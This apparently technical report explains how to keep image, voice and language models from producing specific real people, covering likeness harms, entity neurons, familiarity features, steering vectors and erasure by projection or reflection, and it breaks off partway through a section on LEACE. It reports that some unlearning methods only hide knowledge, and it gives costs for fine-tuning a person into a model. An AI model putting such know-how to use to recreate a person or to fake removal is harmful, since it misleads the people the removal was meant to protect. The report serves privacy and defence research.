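# Steering generative models away from specific real individuals

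## What it means to keep a model from producing a person

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of images, recordings or text and uses them to produce new ones. Because much of that material shows or describes real people, the model can often produce a particular individual on request, such as in a fake photograph, a recording of a sentence the person never spoke, or a biography that may be false. Researchers have developed several ways to stop a model from producing one individual, the target person, without changing how it handles everyone else, the retained people.

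The request behind this work, "do not let this system produce me," can mean at least three things, and a method that satisfies one of them may do nothing for the others.

Keeping a model from producing a person may mean keeping it from producing their face, or more exactly their likeness. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed a century and a half of court cases and concluded that no objective trait defines a likeness. A picture counts if it identifies someone well enough that viewers could be unsure whether it shows the real person. A likeness can therefore include more than the face. In one of the cases, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view.

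Producing a person may also mean producing their voice. Different software does this, and the law has sometimes treated voice separately. In *Midler v. Ford*, for example, a US appeals court confined "likeness" to visual images. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes voice cloning as a task that takes a written text and a sample of someone's speech, and outputs that person's voice speaking the text.

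The remaining meaning covers facts and claims about a person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats personal data in a language model as a learned link between a person, a property and a value (for example, a man, "home town" and the name of the town), provided the model has learned the link well enough for someone to recover it. Models can also make false claims about people. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), the digital rights group noyb describes a complaint it filed in Norway concerning Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT what information it had about him. ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crime was invented, but the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town were correct.

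Holmen's case shows why "facts about me" is the hardest version of the request to define. There was no record of a murder to delete. Staufer notes that models may invent details about people who rarely appear in the training data, so removing true information about someone could plausibly make invention more likely, unless the model also learns to decline questions about them.

### Why people ask

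Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups: damage to reputation, sexual harms, child sexual abuse imagery, threats to security such as extortion and fraud, misrepresentation of a person's culture or identity, misinformation, and "illocutionary" harm, in which a fake forces its subject to deny it.

There are fairly good numbers on the supply of tools for making sexual images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the public repositories Hugging Face and Civitai and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and many had tags or descriptions that pointed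 to sexual use. The researchers relied on this metadata and chose not to generate images, so they measured availability and apparent intent rather than what people made. They also could not count privately shared models.

The financial losses from voice cloning are harder to pin down. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts losses at about $893 million across 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, but some $632 million of that was investment fraud, where the criminals may have imitated a celebrity or may only have used a chatbot to write their messages. The most relevant figure is the little over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. This is probably an undercount, because many victims never realise that AI was involved. Some of the harm is not financial. Hutiri and colleagues discuss a social media channel that synthesised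 the voices of dead children to make the children appear to narrate their own murders.

In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a deepfake can wrong the person it depicts even if nobody but its maker ever sees it. He considers a thought experiment in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman under conditions that guarantee she can never learn of it and nobody else can ever see it. Her welfare, reputation and job are unaffected, but he expects most people would still say that the maker wronged her. He explains this by saying that people have an interest in authority over their own image, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without breaking anything. Some readers may see only a private fantasy by technological means. Kirkpatrick replies that a fantasy stays in someone's head, while a deepfake uses the woman's identifying data as raw material without her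 consent. He concedes that this will not persuade everyone, accepts a stalemate of intuitions at that point, and aims only to explain the wrong to those who already sense one.

Bariach and colleagues hold that most harms arise only when someone distributes an image, because the person who generated it knows that it is fake. Social media platforms can act on those harms. Sexual images and child abuse imagery are exceptions because the harm can begin when the image is generated, and only the people who choose the training data, build the model or deploy it can prevent harm at that stage. On Kirkpatrick's view, there would be many more exceptions.

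### How a person gets into a system

The most obvious way for a model to become able to produce a specific person is through its training data. An image model trained on pictures of many different people tends to produce average, indistinct faces, but with enough pictures of one person it can place that person in new settings and styles. Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for someone when it can produce their likeness from what it has learned, which usually means that a prompt for that person works.

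A model that can't produce a particular person on release can be trained to do so later. Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it, that is, continue training it on a small, specialised set of examples. The usual technique for adding a person is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights (the numbers that training sets) and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough.

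A prompt can supply information about a person as well as a name that the model recognizes from training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who retrains a model from scratch without one individual's data. A user then enters that individual's address and demographic details and asks about their health. By combining these details with patterns learned from many similar people, the model can reveal something sensitive about the individual, even though they were never in its training set. Web search can supply more information. According to noyb, ChatGPT now looks people up online when a user asks who they are.

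Finally, a user can supply a reference sample, a photo or recording from which the model copies a person's face or voice. In "nudify" apps, the model generates a body and takes the identity from an uploaded photo. Voice cloning similarly copies a voice from a speech sample. This can work even if the person never appeared in the model's training data.

Deleting someone's training data addresses only what the model learned from that data. It does nothing about reference samples or details that a user puts in the prompt. A model that has already learned from the data also stays the same until the developer retrains or alters it. Bogen and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide which pictures belong to a person, such as whether to count family photos or photos with the person in the background. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative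 Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own snapshots from places like Disney World. A model could similarly learn a celebrity's likeness from strangers' holiday photos.

### Activations, guidance and identity embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adjusts the numbers using information from other tokens. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which one property varies, such as whether the text is in French. Given an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the dot product h · v measures how far h extends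 along v. Steering means changing h while the model runs, for instance by adding or subtracting a multiple of v, without changing the model's weights. Whether a model has a direction for something as specific as one person is an empirical question.

Many image generators, and some speech generators, are diffusion models. To train an image model, the developer adds random noise to pictures and trains a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of a few dozen steps, until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its content. The network receives this embedding at every step, which is called conditioning.

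Conditioning alone tends to follow the prompt only loosely, so most systems strengthen it with guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the system combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture so far, c the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt, ε the network's prediction of the noise, and w the guidance weight. The difference in brackets is how much the prompt changes the prediction. With w = 0 the system ignores the prompt, with w = 1 it uses the conditional prediction, and larger values (7.5 is a common setting) exaggerate the prompt's effect. Suppose the empty prompt gives 0.20 for some pixel and the real prompt gives 0.24. At w = 7.5 the system uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, which is well above both predictions. When the prompt is a person's name, the bracketed difference points towards that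 person, and some avoidance methods reverse its sign.

An identity embedding is a vector that a separate network computes from a face or a voice. Its developers train that network on many samples of many people, so that samples of the same person land close together and samples of different people land far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

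cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposites. A face recognition system declares a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold set by its operator. Researchers use the same kind of vector to check whether an output still resembles the target person, and many systems that copy from a reference sample take it as their input. In both uses, the vector is an imperfect stand-in for identity. The singer Ariana Grande sued a clothing company over a hired model who allegedly looked strikingly similar to her. A threshold low enough to catch every picture of Grande might also catch that model.

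### Avoidance, removal and how to judge them

Avoidance means the system could still produce or recognise the target person but something keeps it from producing them, while removal means the model itself no longer has the ability. The two can look identical from outside the system.

The difference matters to the people concerned, as the noyb complaints show. In an earlier case about a public figure's incorrect date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts, which is avoidance. noyb objected that European data protection law applies to what a company holds internally as well as to what it shows. In Holmen's case, the false story stopped appearing once ChatGPT began to search the web, and OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version without that feature. Holmen still cannot tell whether any of the story remains in the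 model. A March 2026 review of responses to AI incidents, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, lists no decision or fine in the case.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean eliminating the effect of particular training data, and use "suppression" to mean keeping content out of a model's outputs. Even complete removal in this sense does not guarantee that a model can no longer produce the person whose data was removed, because the model can generalise from other material. Researchers disagree about how far suppression can substitute for removal.

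Whether a method aims at removal or suppression, the target person must be absent from the output, which testers can check with identity embeddings for faces and voices and with questions for facts. The model must also still produce the people it is meant to retain as well as it did before. Bogen and colleagues warn that both removal and suppression tend to affect material they were not meant to, often unpredictably. A crude name filter, such as ChatGPT has used for a few individuals, also affects everyone who shares the name.

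The result also has to hold when someone misspells the name, describes the person instead of naming them, supplies a reference photo, fine-tunes the model, or tries to get around the block. Ordinary testing is weakest in these cases because testers mostly prompt the model in the ways they expect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test of whether that open model would accept the premise of a question about an invented lawsuit involving a real private person. The model rejected the premise almost every time, except in the only low-resource language tested (one with little text available for training), so leaving that language out would have hidden the failure.

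## How models represent a particular person

To steer a model away from one person, a developer has to find something inside the model that represents that person. Researchers have mostly studied representations of very famous people, and their findings differ between models. In some cases, a single neuron strongly affects what a model can recall about one person. More often, the person corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, some of which also respond to other people.

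### Person neurons in CLIP

A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that computes one number from its inputs, and researchers say it fires when that number is high. The idea that one neuron might stand for one person comes from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In 2005, neuroscientists described a neuron in a patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

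In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions. Every CLIP model they examined had a Donald Trump neuron. They labelled about 650 images by hand and found that over 90% of those that drove the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above its zero point related to Trump. The neuron responded to photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats, and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

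Trump is unusual because most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of related neurons, and the Trump neuron is part of the combination for Pence. Jennifer Aniston has no dedicated neuron either, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her. Whether a person gets a neuron seems to depend partly on chance, and partly on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photo shows San Francisco, although the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded in the model's activations as a direction or some more complex shape.

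Goh and colleagues studied the half of CLIP that processes images, but some image generators use the other half, the text encoder, to process prompts. Finding a neuron that responds to a particular person in the image half therefore doesn't show that a generator has a similar unit for drawing that person.

### Entity cells in language models

The CLIP work mostly recorded what makes a neuron fire. In a language model, researchers can also change one neuron and check whether the model can still answer questions about a particular person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in seven models to look for entity cells, its term for single neurons tied to one person, place or other named thing.

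They searched the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer, a block of neurons that processes each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens. Each MLP neuron computes one number from the match between the token's activation and a particular pattern, then adds that number times a fixed output vector to the activation. Qwen2.5-7B, the open model from Alibaba that gave the clearest results, has over half a million of these neurons in 28 layers.

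The search for one entity's cell works as follows:

1. Write several prompts that name the entity but concern different things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".
2. Run each prompt and record the value a of every neuron at the last token of the name.
3. Standardise each value, because some neurons have much larger values than others on any text. Yona and colleagues ran 399 generic prompts to find each neuron's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computed z = (a − μ) / σ.
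4. Give each neuron a stability score S, and take the neuron with the highest score as the candidate cell.

The score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics run over the prompts about that entity. (The researchers also add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose one neuron has z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts about Trump. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 100. Another neuron with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores 12.5. The formula favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. With two values, a neuron can look consistent by luck.

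They applied the method to 200 well-known entities. In Qwen2.5-7B base, the version without chat training, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also ordinary words. Nothing in the procedure favours early layers, so this concentration is some evidence that the model identifies which entity a name refers to near the start of its processing.

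A neuron that fires for a name may have no important effect on the model's output. To test this, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's value by a number that they lowered gradually from 1 to −3. Zero switches the neuron off, and a negative number reverses its effect. They scored recall by how likely the model was to give correct answers, using its answers about unfamiliar names as a baseline. With the multiplier for the Obama neuron at −3, recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons tested, 131 had a substantial effect on their own entity without destabilising the model.

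The study classes only 48 of its 200 entities as people, including gods and legendary figures such as Thor and King Arthur. Of those 48, 26 had cells that passed the test. Lincoln, Queen Victoria and Will Smith had cells that passed, but George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali did not, so fame alone does not give someone a cell that works. The model probably still has a representation of someone as famous as Washington, but changing the highest-scoring neuron was not enough to disrupt it.

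Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, activating a cell when the name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at X to an average over many entities. They then increased the Obama cell's activation at that position. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions the model could answer by this standard when given the real name, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did using the average activation alone.

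The difference is large, but the 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best result. The highest strength was 200 times the normal gap between that entity's value and the average. They note that a single fixed strength would be a fairer test.

These neurons are also fairly robust to how someone writes the name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "Paris" led to one neuron of its own in several scripts, and "FBI" shared another with its full form. A developer who acted on a person's neuron could therefore catch variants that a list of forbidden spellings would miss.

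But some cells may track a word more than an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the method reads neurons. The shared Troy neuron passed the suppression test for the city but failed it for Helen. A developer trying to block one person could therefore also affect people the model is meant to retain, if they share part of that person's name.

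The evidence is weaker in the other six models, although the chat-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B comes close. It had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test, so ordinary chat training barely disturbed them. In the newer Qwen3-8B the Obama test gave noisier results, and only 42 entities survived the filters for the activation experiment. The four models from other developers did worse still:

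| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, entities whose recall returned when researchers activated up to five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, the best of these four, suppressing the target's cell also damaged recall about the control. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data might explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but did not test this. A developer can't assume that a method built on entity cells in one model will work in another.

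### Access and content

Yona and colleagues describe cells like the Obama cell in Qwen2.5 as access points, which let the model reach facts held elsewhere in the network. Their experiment suggests that the Obama cell doesn't store the facts itself. They changed a neuron's value while the model ran, without changing the weights. When they set the multiplier back to 1, the model could answer again, so the facts must still have been there.

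The cell gives the model access to facts about the person, such as their spouse, birthplace and career, but the model can represent those facts quite differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This is compatible with Yona and colleagues' result, because one early neuron can help the model identify Obama before many later ones contribute to the name of his wife.

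There is separate evidence that language models often store facts they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its attempts. They counted it as known only if the model also answered each of four ordinary questions correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions asked for the object of the fact and two asked for its subject.

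GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. The definitions account for some of the gap, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but doesn't count as known if there is even one failure. They don't obviously explain why recall was often more than 25 percentage points worse for rare facts than for popular ones, when encoding differed by only a few points.

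A model that can't answer a question about a minor public figure may still hold facts about them that a better cue, even a small one, would bring out. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that supplies only the first token of an answer and leaves the model to finish it, with wrong first tokens of the same kind as a control. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) calls the general condition "availability without accessibility". Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, so their figures don't measure how much a model retains about someone whose name appears on two or three web pages.

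In the terms used earlier, turning down a handle is avoidance. Removal would have to reach the content too. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Whether a model recognises a name at all

An entity cell concerns one entity, but language models also have more general internal signals for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals in Google's Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and many features fire on inputs that a person can describe.

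Ferrando and colleagues asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they computed the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names on which it fired. Some features fired almost exclusively on one group, and the best worked across all four kinds of entity. For example, a feature for known entities fired on "Michael Jordan", while a feature for unknown entities fired on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

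Steering the chat version of the model with a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction made it decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and also decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction instead made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Attention seems to explain part of this. After the early layers assemble a name, certain attention heads copy facts about that person to the position where the model writes its answer, and the unknown-entity direction reduces how much those heads attend to the name.

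Some unlearning methods aim to make a model respond to the target person's name as it would to an unfamiliar one, which has clear appeal for privacy. But as the example of the invented player shows, a model that has few facts about someone and still processes the name as familiar may make things up, which is the kind of harm Holmen suffered.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later repeated the steering experiment and got a similar result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the rate at which Gemma 2 declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But the steering had pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

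A second test compared different names for the same entity. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used the common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered almost all of this advantage. Copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it, so the information that helped the model was elsewhere in the activation.

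Two other studies support keeping these questions apart. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that a familiarity direction strongly controls refusals in Gemma-4-12B, whereas random directions of the same length only garbled the text. The study does not conclude that the model normally uses this direction to decide when to refuse. By contrast, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated made-up entities, such as a country named Norlandia, from real ones, but pushed the model's output away from refusal. Removing the direction left the model's predictions essentially unchanged.

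A direction can therefore indicate whether a model recognises a name without controlling what the model does next. It can also control the output even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on it. Control may be enough for someone who only wants to stop an output, but it doesn't show that the model no longer represents a person. Che and Li did not examine entity cells, but the same doubt applies to these cells because a multiplier of −3, or a boost of up to 200 times, may give a neuron values that it rarely or never has on normal text.

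### One neuron or many

A model probably can't have a separate neuron for every person. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) argues that a network with more concepts than neurons can't give each concept its own independent axis. It has to use several neurons for one concept and reuse them for others, which researchers call superposition. The usual view, set out in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, is that the meaningful unit is a direction in activation space, to which many neurons may contribute. The space can hold far more directions than neurons if the directions overlap slightly.

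In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that around a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject. It also identified small groups of neurons that handle a single step of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the standard evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

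Tigges and colleagues had measured how many neurons one model needs at a time. In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model is so much bigger that it still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token.

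For the purpose of avoiding a person, I think much of this dispute matters less than it seems to.

Shone and Dunlap mainly examine whether each neuron has a single function, but a developer trying to block one person needs to know whether that person has a neuron of their own. A neuron with a clear function can still cover many people. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they describe a neuron that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Switching it off to block one John would risk affecting the others.

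Che and Li's results give some reason to prefer directions that draw on the whole activation over single features. They used the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names as a direction, then swapped the value along it between matched questions about known and unknown entities. In Gemma 2, giving the known entities the value from the unknown ones reproduced 27% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, compared with 12% for the unknown-entity feature. The opposite swap removed 61% of the difference, compared with 7% for the feature.

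However, the direction did not behave the same way everywhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first swap reproduced 89% of the difference, but the opposite swap removed only 7%, perhaps because later parts of the model compensated. A direction that can produce a behaviour may therefore work poorly for removing it. These directions also track familiarity in general, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model represents one person.

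Current evidence suggests that developers can steer some models away from some famous people by changing a single neuron, but they have to test this for each person. None of these studies shows a dedicated neuron for a private individual. It is safer to assume at first that a model represents a person as a direction in its activation space, although that direction can also overlap with those for other people.

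### Faces as points in weight space

Image models offer another way to study the same problem, because training a separate copy of a model for each face takes little compute. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the weights2weights method, did this for about 65,000 synthetic identities. Each identity had several generated pictures based on one photo from a collection of celebrity faces. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a version of Stable Diffusion on each identity, so that each resulting model could draw one person consistently.

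Each set of LoRA weights is a list of about 100,000 numbers, so each person is a point in a 100,000-dimensional space. Most points in that space would not correspond to any face. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, and represented each person by 1,000 coordinates, one for each of the first 1,000 directions, in their editing experiments.

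To find a direction for an attribute such as gender, they trained a simple classifier to separate the models of people with the attribute from the models of people without it. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the direction n at right angles to it is the one along which the attribute changes fastest. Editing a person means moving their weights along it:

θ_edited = θ + αn

Here θ is the person's original set of weights and α sets the size of the change. The new model draws the same person with, for example, a beard. When the researchers changed people's eyes this way, the edited faces scored 0.72 for preserved identity, compared with 0.52 when they asked for the change in the prompt instead. For gender, the scores were closer, at 0.45 and 0.39.

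The linear directions in this space correspond to attributes that many people share, and a particular person is a combination of positions along all of them. Unlike an entity cell, this representation has no single coordinate to switch off. Moving away from one person also means choosing a direction, which may lead towards someone who looks similar.

The researchers could also pick new coordinates at random and get a model of a realistic person who was not in the dataset. Given a single photo of someone new, they could search for the coordinates that best reproduced the face, even though the space was built from other people's faces. Deleting one person's point would therefore do little to stop someone with a photo from finding it again.

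The study is limited evidence about ordinary image generators. It compares thousands of small add-ons, each trained on one identity, whereas a general model that learned many celebrities together may not arrange them as neatly. The identities were also synthetic, so the results do not show how the space represents a real person whose name the base model has already learned.

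## The geometry of adding, removing and reversing a person's direction

If a model represents a person as a direction in its activation space, a developer can use vector arithmetic to add the person to an output, remove them or replace them with someone else. But directions for different people overlap, so an edit aimed at one person also changes the model's activations for people who resemble them.

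### Finding the direction

Developers usually find a direction by comparing two averages. Let h be the activation at one layer, and let C equal 1 for inputs that involve the target person and 0 for inputs that don't. The steering vector is

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

where E[h | C = 1] is the mean activation with the person and E[h | C = 0] is the mean without them. Developers often rescale s to length 1. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as widely used, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and well-supported choice.

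Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to image generators in *CASteer*. They worked on the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image. To find a direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy, they wrote pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird) and generated both images in each pair from the same random seed. They then subtracted the average layer output for the prompts without Snoopy from the average for the prompts with Snoopy. Using more than 50 pairs made little difference.

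The examples without the person affect the direction as much as the examples with them. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 4) for pictures of the target and (0, 4) for pictures of other people. The difference is (3, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives s = (1, 0). If the developer instead compares the target with landscapes that average (0, 1), the difference is (3, 3). That direction also contains whatever separates any face from a landscape. Removing everything along it would move other people's average from (0, 4) to (−2, 2), so the edit would damage generated faces in general.

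Even closely matched prompts don't isolate a concept perfectly. When Gaintseva and colleagues had a model generate images from steering vectors alone, the vector for "hat" produced only women and girls wearing hats. They had built it from prompts such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", and the subtraction had not fully removed the concept of a girl.

A wide gap between the two averages doesn't guarantee a useful direction either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap and how well steering worked.

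### Adding, erasing and reflecting

If the target's direction is s = (1, 0) and an activation is h = (3, 4), the target's component in h is the dot product h · s = 3.

Adding the direction makes the model imitate the person:

h_new = h + αs

Starting from (0, 4), an activation with none of the target in it, adding 3s gives (3, 4).

No fixed multiple of the person's direction s will remove the person from every activation, because activations contain different amounts of s. If s = (1, 0), subtracting 2s from (3, 4) leaves (1, 4), which still contains some of the person, while subtracting 5s overshoots to (−2, 4). The right amount can vary even within one picture, because an image model computes a separate activation for each patch, and the person may fill one patch and be absent from the next.

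Erasure by projection solves this by subtracting exactly as much as is there:

h_new = h − (h · s)s = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

Reflection subtracts twice as much, which reverses the target's component:

h_new = h − 2(h · s)s = (3, 4) − 6(1, 0) = (−3, 4)

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, measuring the component before subtracting made a large difference. Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP to score how well pictures matched the word "Snoopy", and the original model scored 78.5 on Snoopy prompts. Subtracting a fixed amount lowered the score to 76.3, and doubling that amount lowered it to 72.7 but badly distorted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Reflection, which subtracts an amount proportional to the dot product, lowered it to 45.8 with less distortion.

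CASteer's standard way to erase a concept is reflection, partly because it keeps the activation's length. In the example, h has length 5 before and after reflection, but projection shortens it to 4. Reflection also discards no information, since reflecting (−3, 4) again gives back (3, 4). This report counts reflection as avoidance, even though it can affect the output more strongly than projection does.

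When an activation has a negative component along s, reflection makes that component positive, which adds some of the target to a picture that had none. CASteer can prevent this by clipping, which means changing an activation only if its dot product with s is positive. The effect appeared when CASteer was used to erase nudity from the image model SANA at double the usual strength. Without clipping, a detector found 21 exposed body parts in the test images, up from 9 at the usual strength. With clipping, it found 2 at both strengths.

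### What happens to a lookalike

Now suppose the model also represents someone who resembles the target, with direction (0.6, 0.8). This vector has length 1, and its cosine similarity to s is 0.6. Nobody asked to remove this person, but erasing s removes the part of their direction that they share with the target:

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The lookalike's representation is now a fifth shorter and points somewhere else. The table adds another person, whose direction leans away from the target's.

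| Activation | After erasure | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Target, (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Lookalike, (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Person unlike the target, (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

After erasure, the lookalike and the person unlike the target have the same representation, because they differed only in how much they resembled the target. Reflection keeps their representations distinct but swaps them. Clipping would protect the person unlike the target, whose dot product with s is negative, but not the lookalike.

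The target's activation in this example, (3, 4), is also exactly five times the lookalike's direction, so the same activation could come from a picture of the target or from a strong response to the lookalike. Projection has the same effect in both cases because it depends only on the dot product with s, which is 3 in each.

If a person's direction has cosine similarity c with s, erasing s leaves that direction with √(1 − c²) of its original length. A direction with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its length, while one with a similarity of 0.9 keeps only 44%. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02 in magnitude, so most unrelated concepts should hardly change. But the directions for people's faces are not random, so developers have to measure how much erasing s damages similar faces.

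Experiments with cartoon characters give a first indication of how removing one identity affects others. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy from the larger image model SDXL, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 74.3 to 48.7. The score for Mickey Mouse also fell, from 73.1 to 68.5, but Pikachu's stayed at 72.7 and the score for ordinary dogs barely changed. CLIP scores only measure how well a picture matches a name, so they can miss changes to a face that a friend of the person would notice.

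### The smallest edit that hides a label

Projection is one of many edits that remove the difference between two averages. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the edit that does this while changing the activations least.

Let X be an activation, treated as a random quantity, and let Z be a label that equals 1 when the target is present and 0 otherwise. The covariance Cov(X, Z) measures whether each number in X tends to rise or fall with the label. For a yes-or-no label, with p the share of examples that show the target, it works out as

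Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p) · (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

This is the steering vector multiplied by a constant, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

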